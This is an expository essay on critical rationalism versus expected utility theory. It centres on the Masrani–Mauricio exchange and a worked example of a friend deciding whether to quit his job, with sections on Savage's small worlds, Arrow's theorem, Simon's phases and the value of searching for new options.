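# Critical rationalism, expected utility and the creation of new options

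## Two accounts of how to decide

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational person chooses when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its central rule is to choose the option whose possible results are best on average, weighted by how likely each one is. Critical rationalism is a theory of knowledge that the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper developed from the 1930s on. Popper held that knowledge grows when people guess at solutions to their problems and then look for faults in the guesses. Some of his followers, above all the physicist David Deutsch, have extended that idea from science to everyday choice. They object that expected utility theory starts with a given list of options, when most of deciding consists in coming up with the list. Defenders of the theory answer that looking for more options is itself something a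 person can choose to do, so the rule covers it too.

Both sides accept that people should think up alternatives before a large decision, but they disagree about whether a rule for ranking options also explains how people create them.

### Expected utility and the friend's job

An option (also called an act or an alternative) is something a person can decide to do in a given situation. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result and that the person does not control. An option and a state together determine an outcome, which is what the person ends up with. Utility is a number for how good the person considers an outcome. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person's credences in all the possible states add up to 1. Mauricio, a student of political science, economics and philosophy who defended the theory in an online exchange in 2020, gives an everyday example.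 Someone's confidence that it will rain tomorrow, together with what they want, has a big influence on whether they pack an umbrella.

The formula puts these pieces together. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives it in a form that comes to this, for an option A and possible states S₁ to Sₘ:

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + p(S₂) × u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) × u(Oₘ)

Here p(S₁) is the credence in the first state and u(O₁) is the utility of the outcome that A would lead to in that state. An option's expected utility is found by multiplying credence by utility in each state and adding up the products. Maximising expected utility (MEU) is the rule that one should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

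In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Vaden Masrani describes a friend who asked for advice on whether to quit his job. Masrani gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the friend thinks there is a 50% chance that better work is available to him.

| Option | Better work is within reach (credence 0.5) | No better work is within reach (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
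|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Stay | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Quitting comes to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. Staying is worth 50 whatever the state. By MEU he should quit.

The usual way to explain what "worth 50" means, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, uses gambles. We ask the friend what chance of getting the best outcome in the table, rather than the worst, would make a gamble as good to him as keeping his present job. If staying is worth 50, the worst outcome 10 and the best 100, his answer must have been four in nine, or about 44%, because 50 is four ninths of the way from 10 to 100. The only reason for him to quit is that his credence that quitting will turn out well, 50%, is slightly higher than that. If his credence were 40%, quitting would be worth 46 and he should stay.

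The size of the numbers has no meaning beyond this. Thoma's example is a choice about spending a year living on a boat, with utilities of 200 or 20 for going and 100 for staying at home, which happen to be double the friend's. The verdict is the same, with an expected utility of 110 for going and 100 for staying. Utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit, so changing either does not affect the choice.

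Masrani thought that comparing the two expected utilities would be useless advice for someone who wanted help, so he suggested that his friend look for other options instead. He asked why his friend wanted to quit, whether he could change something about the job, and whether he could go part-time or take a leave of absence. They then worked through the consequences of each possibility and came up with more as they went.

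None of those options is in the table. An option worth more than 55 would change the recommended choice, but calculating expected utility doesn't add options to the table.

### What the theorems prove, and Savage's small worlds

The case for MEU depends largely on representation theorems, which are proofs that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, even if they do no sums and have never heard of it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known early one in 1944. Steele and Stefánsson set out its four axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Completeness means that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if they like C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, they like C at least as much as A. Continuity means that some gamble between a worse and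 a better option is exactly as good as an option ranked between them, as with the friend's four chances in nine. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble with B as a prize is at least as good as the same gamble with A in B's place.

Some people dispute these axioms. Many who consider a famous pair of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais make choices that violate independence, and see nothing irrational in doing so. Even if someone accepts every axiom, the axioms constrain only how their preferences fit together, not what they prefer. Masrani, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher of physics David Wallace. A person who wants to jump into an alligator pit doesn't violate the axioms by wanting that. They would violate them if they preferred the alligators to the beach and the beach to a snake pit,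 but didn't prefer the alligators to the snakes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a person's credences and their utilities from their preferences, and most economists mean his theory when they speak of rational choice under uncertainty. To get this result, Savage counted any assignment of outcomes to states as an act and required the person to have preferences over all such acts. Some of these are acts nobody could perform, such as Steele and Stefánsson's example of having a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

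In the friend's case there are two states and three outcomes (better work, no work he likes, the present job), which makes nine acts in Savage's sense. That is many more than the friend can actually do, and one of them, landing the better work whether or not it exists, is impossible. The nine also leave out part-time work, which he might most want to do, because nobody listed it as an outcome. Savage's theory takes the states and outcomes as given, and these determine the acts.

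Savage knew that this limited where his theory applied. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and offered his theory as an account of the first. His son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes his remark that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess on this principle is utterly beyond human power. The rules of chess fix every legal move, but there are too many lines of play to examine. With a picnic, it is also hard to say when the list of possibilities is complete.

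Savage called a situation in which the principle does work a "small world". The economist Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, explains the term with two proverbs. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) adds that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. On Binmore's reading, the restriction follows from the purpose of the axioms, which is to test whether a person's judgements are consistent with one another. A person can make them consistent only by working out in advance what they would think on receiving each piece of information that might arrive. A gambler in a casino can do that, but a scientist can't, because nobody can guess which possibilities later science will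 take seriously.

Some decision theorists are less strict than Savage. According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce holds that everyone works with simplified versions of their real problem, and that this is rational as long as they have good reason to think the full version would give the same answer. For Joyce, each act in a simplified problem stands for a bundle of more specific ones. "Stay" would then cover every way of staying, including part-time, and the friend's table is wrong if he reached the figure of 50 by imagining only that things carry on as before. The friend still needs some idea of what is in the bundle.

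### Critical rationalism

Popper wrote mainly about science. A scientist starts with a problem, such as an observation that the accepted theory cannot explain, and makes a conjecture, or guess, about the solution. It does not matter where the guess comes from. The scientist and everyone else then look for errors in it, by argument or experiment. If they find any, they drop or change the guess, and any new version is criticized in turn. Masrani compares the process to evolution, with conjecture as mutation and criticism as selection.

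Popper was a fallibilist, who held that people can be wrong about anything, including refutations. The LessWrong user curi points this out in *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, objecting to a summary that both critics and admirers of Popper often give, that theories can never be proved true, only false. (LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning, and many of its members use probability theory as their model of it.) An experiment that seems to refute a theory may itself contain a mistake. Criticism can therefore give a reason to reject the theory for now, but that reason is open to criticism too.

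Popper did not think ideas need to be justified. On the traditional account, a belief counts as knowledge only if something supports it, such as evidence or a more basic belief. That support then needs its own support, and so on without end, unless one stops at something that has none. Popper avoided this regress by holding that an idea needs no support to be worth considering, and that we can keep it until someone finds a good objection to it.

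This puts him at odds with Bayesians, who hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and change by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The physicist E. T. Jaynes opens his textbook on probability with a policeman who draws a conclusion that his evidence does not strictly prove, and asks the reader to grant that the inference has some degree of validity. Curi does not grant this. The evidence is also consistent with other conclusions, and curi asks what "supports" adds to "is consistent with". A Bayesian would answer that evidence supports a conclusion if it makes the conclusion more probable, but a Popperian will ask what entitles anyone to those probabilities. If there is no such thing as partial support, the friend's credence of 0.5 records how he feels about his prospects and gives him no reason to quit.

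Other LessWrong users replied that Popper had only moved the problem, since one still has to know which criticisms are valid. They also asked why, if ideas need no justification, people shouldn't believe anything they like. Curi answered that being arbitrary is itself a criticism, so arbitrary ideas can be rejected on that ground. This answers the second objection better than the first, because somebody still has to judge whether a criticism succeeds. Curi was content to leave that judgment to common-sense standards that are themselves open to revision. Masrani, who is more relaxed about the problem than curi, allows that his method and MEU both run into a regress and both depend on a kind of creativity that nobody understands.

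There is also some disagreement about how to apply the view to decisions. One formulation, from the LessWrong thread *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, is that people should believe whichever hypothesis has best survived serious criticism so far. Curi called this misleading, since Popper did not think of knowledge in terms of what people believe. Masrani's version avoids the difficulty by applying the test to actions. The decision-maker thinks up some options, with an argument that each would turn out well, then criticises them as hard as possible and gets other people to do the same. They repeat this, adding new options, for as long as the importance of the decision warrants. They then choose the option that has best survived, and if more than one is left, they keep going.

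Suppose the friend wants to quit because he is worn out. Quitting would mean losing his income and some colleagues he likes, but if he stays he will go on being worn out. So he looks for an option that avoids both objections. A four-day week might, but if his employer would expect five days' work in four, that proposal needs changing too.

Masrani also presents MEU as a procedure, in which the agent creatively generates the actions, consequences, utilities and probabilities, computes the expected utility of each action, and chooses the action with the highest. Both of his procedures start with creating options. His critical rationalist returns to this step whenever a criticism succeeds, while his expected-utility maximiser does it once, before calculating. Defenders of MEU dispute that it limits anyone to a single round.

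### How the dispute arose

Popper set out his method in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in 1959. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's book date from the same decades.

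Deutsch brought the two subjects together in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he treated the creation of new options as central to decision-making. In April 2011, Popper's followers and Bayesians argued at length on LessWrong. One thread, prompted by a paper by the economist Max Albert in favour of critical rationalism, drew 274 comments. Participants mostly debated knowledge and rarely discussed choice. Several asked curi for a worked example in which Bayesian reasoning gives the wrong answer and Popper's gives the right one, and others complained about his tone. At least one reader concluded that the two views might complement each other.

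The question of options came up most directly in seven letters that Masrani and Mauricio published on Masrani's website in 2020. The letters grew out of Masrani's criticism of how effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, use probabilities, especially for one-off events such as human extinction. Masrani knew the mathematics from his own research on Bayesian methods for machine learning, but he objected to numbers that were not based on measurements. Mauricio replied, and Masrani answered that MEU could not be how people decide, because some other process must first determine which actions to consider and what numbers to assign to them.

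In *Human Decision Making*, Mauricio argued for keeping the expected utility rule because it accounts for both how good an outcome is and how likely it is, and because no other rule does better over many trials when credences are accurate. He also knew of no other general method with similar attractions, and asked how Masrani made decisions without the rule. Masrani's reply included the story of the friend and his job. In *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, Mauricio answered that generating new options is always one of a person's options, and often has high expected value.

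They ended the exchange on good terms but without agreeing. In *Closing thoughts (Vaden)*, Masrani wrote that he was more uninterested in MEU as an ideal than opposed to it, and cared more about what works in practice. In *Closing thoughts (Mauricio)*, Mauricio still held to the ideal, but in a note added on 17 September 2020 he moved partway towards Masrani's position in the original dispute. He now thought that people's credences mean little where data are scarce and groupthink is likely. Masrani returned to alternatives to decision theory in a 2021 essay, part of a series against longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most. In *A sequence against strong longtermism*, which introduced the finished series, he thanked several critics without whom it would not exist, Mauricio in particular.

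## The critical-rationalist case: deciding is mostly creating options

Masrani took his main argument from Deutsch. "Choices", the thirteenth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, is largely about elections, but in one passage Deutsch also discusses how an individual makes a decision. Masrani quotes that passage at length in a footnote to the letter about his friend's job.

### Deutsch's argument

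Deutsch starts from the idea that when a decision takes any thought, each option comes with an explanation, at least a tentative one, of why it might be best. Choosing an option therefore means choosing its explanation. The friend who is considering quitting is thinking something like "My job is wearing me out, and I'd recover without it". If he quits for that reason, he has accepted that explanation of his situation.

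People usually picture the next step as weighing, but Deutsch argues that something like weighing happens only at the end of deciding, in the one phase that takes no creative thought. In the usual picture, the decision-maker already has some options and applies a fixed formula to pick one. As examples of the weighing image, Deutsch mentions the scales that statues of Justice hold and the idea, which he rejects, that scientists should accept whichever theory has the greatest weight of evidence behind it. He borrows Thomas Edison's remark that genius is mostly perspiration, with a little inspiration. The usual model covers the perspiration but leaves out the inspiration, without which there would be no options to choose between.

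Deutsch's last premise concerns good explanations, which he defines as hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change their details without spoiling them. His best-known example is the seasons. The Greeks explained winter by Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different reason for leaving would have explained it just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitution. Deutsch infers that a problem has only one good explanation, and that a person who has found it no longer feels drawn to the alternatives, because they have refuted them rather than outweighed them. He concludes that deciding is mainly a matter of creating new options and changing or dropping existing ones.

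In the friend's case, it matters whether an option is refuted or outweighed. His table favoured quitting only narrowly, so a small drop in his confidence would make it favour staying again. On Deutsch's view, a result that close suggests that the friend hasn't solved his problem, and settling whether his credence should be 0.5 or 0.43 wouldn't solve it. If he finds an arrangement that lets him recover and keep most of his pay, staying on the old terms is refuted. He would then need a reason to think the old terms weren't wearing him out, rather than a slight change in the odds, to reconsider them.

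Critical rationalists treat aims in the same way. In *The goals misconception*, on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester considers a person choosing breakfast. They think of boiled eggs and cereal, but have no time for eggs, so they pick cereal. On another day they wake up without an appetite and decide not to eat. Had they treated breakfast as a fixed goal, they would have missed that option. One commenter objected, correctly, that anyone who solves a problem has some goal, but Forrester's complaint is about goals that a person won't reconsider. An expected utility calculation takes utilities as given, so the person has to question them at some other time.

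A defender of MEU can accept more of this than it might seem. Someone who packs an umbrella because rain is fairly likely and they hate getting wet has an explanation for packing it, and that explanation is an expected utility calculation in words. Some psychological work also supports the idea that people choose explanations. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, includes a model in which people build a plausible explanation of the information they have and then make the decision that fits it. But the model covers only certain situations, and a description of how people decide doesn't settle how they should.

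The weakest premise is that there is only one good explanation. That may be true of planetary motion, but two flats to rent can both be good. A commenter on Forrester's post complained that neither Popper nor Deutsch had given a method for getting down to exactly one surviving idea. Chance is also a difficulty, because the friend may understand why quitting could succeed and why it could fail, and still not know whether better work exists. A critical rationalist would tell him to look for an option that doesn't depend on the answer, such as applying for other jobs before he resigns. That is good advice, but a patient choosing between a risky operation and a slow illness may have no such option, and would then need to consider the odds.

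### Arrow's theorem inside one mind

Deutsch also has a more formal argument against weighing, which relies on a theorem about group decisions by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces the theorem with an older puzzle in which three people rank three alternatives. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

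Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. With at least two voters and three alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always yields a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking has A above B.
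- No single voter gets their way whatever the others prefer.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on where they put C.

Deutsch applies Arrow's theorem to a single person's thinking, treating each piece of evidence, feeling, value or argument as a voter and the whole person as the group. A rational person's weighing of these should meet certain conditions. For example, someone who has settled on an option and then gets further evidence in its favour should still prefer it. The theorem then seems to imply that all thinking is irrational unless one consideration is a dictator that overrides the rest, in which case one has to ask how the dictator chooses. Deutsch takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the model of decision-making as weighing.

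To test the argument, suppose the friend adds part-time work to his list and scores each option on three things he cares about. The numbers are again invented.

| Option | Rest | Enjoyment of the work | Career | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Go part-time | 7 | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| Stay | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If he only ranks the options within each column, he gets the same circle as the voters. Quitting beats part-time work on rest and career, part-time work beats staying on rest and enjoyment, and staying beats quitting on enjoyment and career. If he uses the scores, the circle disappears and part-time work wins with a score of 19.

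Arrow deliberately left this kind of information out and allowed only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that having numbers is not enough to escape the theorem unless one voter's numbers can be compared with another's. The friend's table shows why. If he multiplies the career column by ten, the totals become 60, 46 and 66, and he should stay. So he has to know how much career he would give up for how much rest. He can work this out by asking himself what he would accept, whereas two strangers have no obvious way to settle such a question between them.

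MEU uses both kinds of information. The friend has already combined rest, enjoyment and career into one utility for each outcome, and his answers about gambles put all the outcomes on one scale. The two states in his original table resemble voters, since quitting was better in one and staying in the other, but their utilities are comparable and his credences supply the weights. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such a weighted sum, so Deutsch's argument doesn't refute MEU. Masrani offered the argument as an aside and told Mauricio he didn't need to answer it.

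A more modest version is more promising. The friend has to arrive at his utilities somehow, and if he had only a separate ranking for each consideration, Arrow's result would apply at that stage. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May used the result to explain why people in experiments often gave circular preferences when asked to compare options two at a time. He suggested that they preferred whichever option was better on more of their criteria.

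Philosophers of science have made a similar argument about evidence. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, considers three hypotheses about whether influenza spreads by direct contact, large droplets or tiny airborne particles. Researchers have several kinds of evidence, including patterns of infection, animal experiments and mathematical models, and these may favour different hypotheses. Stegenga proves that no method of combining their rankings meets conditions like Arrow's. He allows that the result doesn't hold where scientists can measure how strongly each kind of evidence supports each hypothesis, but he thinks they usually can't do so with any precision. Cresto and Tajer, in *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice* (2020), describe a parallel result by Samir Okasha, in which the virtues of a scientific theory take the place of voters.

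Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that scientists compare kinds of evidence all the time. Choosing which evidence to consider already gives some of it a weight above zero and the rest a weight of zero. In his example, three kinds of evidence rank hypotheses x, y and z in a cycle. When the hypotheses are scored and the kinds of evidence are weighted equally, y comes first. If the third kind turns out to be far more reliable than the other two, z comes first with 1.03, against 0.2 for its nearest rival. It would be odd to discard that information and declare a deadlock.

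Lehtinen's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but he concedes a point that helps Deutsch. He agrees with Okasha that there is no algorithm for judging how important or reliable each kind of evidence is, and he thinks nobody should apply a formula for combining evidence before looking at the evidence. We can still weigh evidence on this view, but we have to set the weights by judgement rather than by a formula fixed in advance.

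The philosopher Susan Hurley raised another objection to putting criteria in the place of voters. A moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of alternatives in only one way, so a method for combining criteria doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings. This objection works well against applying Arrow's theorem to a single decision, but less well against Deutsch, who criticizes a formula meant to work for any decision and any evidence.

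Deutsch's main point doesn't depend on the theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow's problem arises only after someone has fixed the alternatives. Even a perfect way of combining rankings couldn't produce an alternative that nobody had ranked. Part-time work won in the friend's table because somebody had thought of adding it.

### Simon's three phases

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on decision-making in organisations, reached this conclusion without Popper. He divided deciding into phases. LittleSis' *Herb Simon (Deceased)* lists them as intelligence, design and choice. Intelligence, in the military sense, means finding out that there is something to decide. Design means working out possible courses of action, and choice means picking one. Simon's choice phase is what Deutsch calls the end of decision-making.

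In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that any model of rational choice has to take some things as given. The usual models take as given the set of alternatives and the payoff of each. He added that the constraints on a decision may lie inside the decision-maker as well as in the outside world. If the friend never thinks of part-time work, his choice is as narrow as if his employer had forbidden it.

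Simon drew a milder conclusion from this than Deutsch did. He thought expected utility theory covered choosing between options, but not framing a problem or finding the options. It doesn't follow that people shouldn't use credences and utilities when they choose, or that a good decision is one whose rivals have been refuted. Someone can therefore accept Simon's point and reject everything Popper said about justification, so the critical rationalists' complaint about options is easier to defend than the theory of knowledge they rest it on.

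They do disagree with Simon about the order of events. In a scheme of phases, design ends when choice begins. Mintzberg (1995) criticised the research that grew out of Simon's sequential stages, partly for cutting the decision-maker off from history and experience. The psychologist Charles Gettys kept to a similar order. His *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* reports on three years of work for the US Navy on how people think up acts and outcomes, both of which he classed as coming before a decision. Deutsch thinks most of the deciding happens while people are thinking these up. He would also expect people to go back to doing so, since finding a fault in one option often suggests the next.

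### Masrani's procedure and its advantages

Masrani's procedure puts Deutsch's argument into steps, which the table sets beside his steps for MEU.

| Step | Maximising expected utility | Critical rationalism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a set of actions, their consequences, a utility function and the probabilities. | Create a set of actions, with arguments that each will lead to something desirable. |
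| 2 | Compute the expected utility of each action. | Criticise each action as much as possible, and have other people criticise it. |
| 3 | Choose the action with the highest. | Repeat the first two steps, for longer if the decision is more important. |
| 4 | | Choose the action that best survives. If there is more than one, keep going. |

He illustrates the right-hand column with a story by the blogger Scott Alexander. NASA warns the American president that a flying saucer will land within a day, and nobody has a statistical model of what aliens do. Alexander argued that the president will still decide something, and that any decision implies a probability judgement. If the president alerts the military and not the banana plantations, he does so because he thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

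In Masrani's version, the president thinks of several actions and immediately rules out alerting the banana plantations, because that wouldn't accomplish anything. He asks his advisers what would happen if he alerted the military. In the end he puts the military on alert and decides to call his Israeli allies only if the situation escalates.

Alexander could reply that "wouldn't accomplish anything" is a probability judgement too, and in the banana example the two accounts are hard to tell apart. They differ more over the president's final plan, which is to call the allies only if things get worse. That plan wasn't one of the actions the president started with. He reached it by finding fault with the simpler ones, and Alexander's account has no step for this.

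Masrani claims five advantages for his procedure, one of which is that it includes expected utility maximisation. A low expected utility is a criticism of an option, and he accepts it as a good one where the actions and utilities are clear and there are many trials, as when a program learns to play Go. Where they aren't clear, people can criticise in words or pictures without putting numbers on everything. His condition about many trials looks too strict. If a raffle has a thousand tickets at £2 each and a single prize of £500, a ticket wins 50p on average. That is a good reason for someone who only cares about the money not to buy one, even if they never enter another raffle.

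He also says his approach keeps everything effective altruists care about. He shares their worry about AI systems whose aims conflict with people's, and explains that Alexander, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others successfully criticised his first decision, to do nothing. This may reassure readers who think giving up MEU means giving up their causes, but it isn't a reason to prefer one procedure over the other.

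A stronger claim is that people can maximise expected utility in practice. Masrani's counterexample is deciding which sentence to write next. He tries one, imagines what someone might say against it and changes it, and he never multiplies a utility by a probability. He also quotes LessWrong, which describes expected utility maximisation as usually intractable to calculate. Many of the theory's defenders agree, and regard it as a standard for judging decisions rather than a method for making them.

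Masrani also values his procedure because it yields advice that people wouldn't otherwise follow. He thinks people should arrange their lives to get more criticism, which most avoid because it is unpleasant. This makes the theory more useful than a platitude like "talk to people", provided that people who follow the advice decide better.

The remaining advantage is that criticism suggests options a decision table leaves out, as it did for his friend.

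It is less clear what MEU neglects, since both procedures begin by creating options and neither explains how people do it. Masrani can say that criticism helps with the next round of creation in a way that an expected utility doesn't. The friend can learn what a better option would have to fix from "You would still be worn out", but not from "Staying is worth 50". A defender of MEU might answer that the friend can look at how he arrived at the 50. In the table with separate columns, staying scored 0 for rest, which is just as good a hint. But then he is using the reasons behind the number, and the total has added nothing to them. The remaining complaint is that MEU gives people a way to compare the options they have, but to find better ones they have to go back to the considerations that the calculation summed up.

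*The Credence Assumption* restated the view in 2021 as "evolutionary decision making". A friend of Masrani's had worried that without an explicit rule, people could make things up to support whatever they already wanted. Masrani agreed that people make up their options, as they do all theories, but argued that criticism keeps them honest. He gave the example of someone telling their family that they have taken up drinking and driving. The example is easy because nearly everyone agrees about drink-driving. Masrani had complained in his letters to Mauricio that half of America regards one television host as an expert and the other half regards another, largely depending on where they live, and people can choose their critics in the same way.

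In the same essay, Masrani uses a thought experiment to argue against wanting a perfect rule at all. He imagines a device behind the ear that tells its owner what to do every ten seconds and is never wrong. He expects most people to find this repulsive, and argues that someone with an infallible guide would have no use for critical thinking. That may be so, but MEU can give wrong answers, because it relies on each person's own credences, utilities and list of options, and they can be wrong about all three.

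### Updating and invention

Critical rationalists make a similar complaint about how Bayesians say people should change their minds. When new evidence E comes in, a Bayesian updates their credence in a hypothesis H by Bayes' rule:

new credence in H = old credence in H × p(E given H) ÷ p(E)

Here p(E given H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and p(E) is how probable it was overall. Suppose the friend has a credence of 0.6 that the work itself is wearing him out and 0.4 that his manager is. Then the manager goes away for a fortnight and the friend feels no better. He thinks there was an 80% chance of that if the work is to blame and a 20% chance if the manager is. The overall chance was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so his credence that it's the work rises to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86.

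Now suppose the real cause is his two-hour commute, which hasn't occurred to him. He has updated correctly, but he is now more confident of something false, because the rule could only move credence between the two explanations on his list. If he had thought of the commute, he would probably also have thought of another option, working from home.

Samuel Kuypers gives the general view behind this complaint in *How People Can Be Rational Despite Being Fallible*. He argues that being rational means looking for errors in existing ideas and correcting them by creating better ones. He rejects defining rationality as holding true beliefs, since Newton's theory of gravity turned out to be false and Newton wasn't irrational to propose it. He sees the same kind of error correction outside science. Phones used to have fixed keyboards, which made it hard to offer software that needed different controls,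 and the touchscreen solved that problem.

In the discussion under the essay, a reader pointed out that Bayesians could call updating a form of error correction, and asked what the difference was. The reader suggested that updating can only reweight the explanations a person already has. Kepler described how the planets move, but explaining why took Newton's idea of gravity, which no amount of reweighting would have produced. Kuypers agreed that people can produce new ideas and that updating doesn't allow for this. He added that a theory's explanatory power has many dimensions, which makes it hard to capture in a single number.

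The point about reweighting is correct because it follows from the rule itself. How far it counts against Bayesians depends on what they claim. Mauricio had suggested to Masrani that people are born with some values and credences and with ways of updating them, and work roughly like a computer from there. Masrani answered that this would be decision theory plus further software that evolution had supplied, and Kuypers's argument gives a reason to think that much of our decision-making depends on that software. A Bayesian who offers the rule only as a way to treat hypotheses that someone has already thought of has nothing to retract, and can also keep some credence for "something else". If the friend had done so, his tired fortnight might have raised that credence and made him look further, but he would still have had to think of the commute himself.

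## The expected-utility reply: generating options is itself an option

Mauricio replies to the story of the friend and his job in one paragraph near the end of a long letter, under the heading "Loose Ends". There he answers Masrani's complaint that MEU neglects the creation of new options.

### The inclusion argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Looking for new options is something a person can decide to do, so it can go on the list of options.
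2. Most people's experience gives them good reason to assign it a high expected utility, especially when the decision is important and they haven't already spent a long time looking.
3. Someone who neglects it when it has the highest expected utility has therefore failed to maximise expected utility.
4. An argument that people decide badly when they neglect new options is then an argument that they decide badly when they fail to maximise. So Masrani's complaint supports MEU as an ideal.

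On this view, the friend's table should have had a third row, "Look for something better", alongside "Quit" and "Stay". If that row has the highest expected utility, quitting was never the right choice under MEU.

Mauricio treats criticism and the search for information in the same way. He imagines many people who must each decide whether to quarantine without knowing whether they have an illness. If they all make the same choice, some will end up much worse off than they needed to be. If they get tested first, each can act on the result, so getting tested is often the option with the highest expected utility. He concludes that MEU includes everything a critical rationalist would want people to do. He knows that Masrani has claimed the reverse, that critical rationalism includes MEU, and he doubts that it matters much which theory includes the other.

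He granted that explicit critical rationalism is better than explicit MEU at helping people remember that they can look for new options and how important this is. He was happy to accept most of critical rationalism as a way of making decisions. But he still thought that the best decision is always the one that maximises expected utility, and that it sometimes helps to calculate it, because a choice implies credences and people can ask themselves whether they really hold them.

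The step from "people should look for options" to "this supports MEU" is the weakest in the argument. The friend should look for options under both theories, so the benefit of looking is not evidence for one over the other. Masrani can explain the benefit without mentioning expected utility, by saying that the friend had a problem that neither quitting nor staying solved. The argument does show that MEU is compatible with a great deal of option generation, which is enough to answer the charge that MEU neglects it.

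Some other rules can't do this. Maximin, for example, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The friend's worst outcome is 10 if he quits and 50 if he stays, so by maximin he should stay. Suppose he could also spend some effort looking for something better. At worst he would find nothing, and the wasted effort would leave him slightly below 50. By maximin he should therefore never look, however good his chances. MEU avoids this result because it takes the chance of success into account.

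The last step also relies on MEU being the right standard for a decision that the friend will make only once, which Masrani denied. Mauricio spends most of the letter on this point. His simpler argument is that good forecasters' credences correlate with what happens, so people who act on such credences tend to do better over a lifetime of decisions. He notices that "tend to" brings probability back in, which makes the argument circular. His other argument starts from the idea that the universe is infinite, or so vast that a great many people exactly like the friend, with the same information, face the same choice and will make it the same way. Better work exists for only some of them. The friend should therefore choose the option with the best average result across all of them, and his credence is an estimate of how many will find better work. Anyone who doubts that distant duplicates matter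 to whether the friend should resign will prefer the defence from the representation theorems.

### What a week's thought is worth

Whether the friend should look depends on three quantities. Call the expected utility of the best option he already has "best", the expected utility of the best new option that turns up X, and the cost of looking c. Looking is worth its cost when

E[max(X − best, 0)] > c

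E is the average over everything that might turn up, weighted by his credences. The expression inside the brackets is his gain, which is how much better the new option is than the best old one. If the new option is no better, his gain is zero, because he can still choose the old one.

Suppose that a week's thought would cost him 2, on the same scale as his other utilities, because he loses some sleep and spends another week in a job that wears him out. He believes that he has a 0.3 chance of coming up with an option worth 80, and that otherwise he'll find nothing useful. (Where he could get the 0.3 and the 80 from is a separate problem.)

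| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Quit now | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 | 55 |
| Stay | 50 in either state | 50 |
| Think for a week, then choose | 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 80 − 2 | 60.5 |

The formula gives the same answer. His expected gain is 0.3 × (80 − 55) = 7.5, and subtracting the cost of 2 leaves him 5.5 better off than if he quit now.

If he finds nothing, he can still quit, so it would be a mistake to value thinking at only 0.3 × 80 = 24 and conclude that it is much worse than quitting. But suppose his employer is offering a payment to anyone who resigns by Friday, and without it quitting would be worth less than staying. If he spent the week thinking and found nothing, he would then stay, which is worth 50. Thinking would be worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 − 2 = 57, still slightly more than the 55 he would get by quitting now.

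Trying to think of a better option is worthwhile only if the friend's chance of success is above the break-even point of 0.08, where the chance multiplied by 25 equals 2. With the Friday deadline, the break-even chance rises to about 0.23. These figures are more useful than the 60.5 because the friend doesn't need an exact credence. He only has to judge whether his chance of thinking of something much better within a week is above or below 8%. Mauricio's remark about implied credences also applies here. If the friend accepts the other numbers and still wants to hand in his notice today, he is acting as if his chance were below 8%, and he may realise that he doesn't believe that.

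The example so far gives him only one week to search. Suppose instead that he can search for as long as he likes. Each week costs 2 and gives him an independent 0.3 chance of finding the option worth 80, and he stops as soon as he finds it. The value of having n weeks to search is 0.3 × 80, plus 0.7 times the value of having n − 1 weeks, minus 2.

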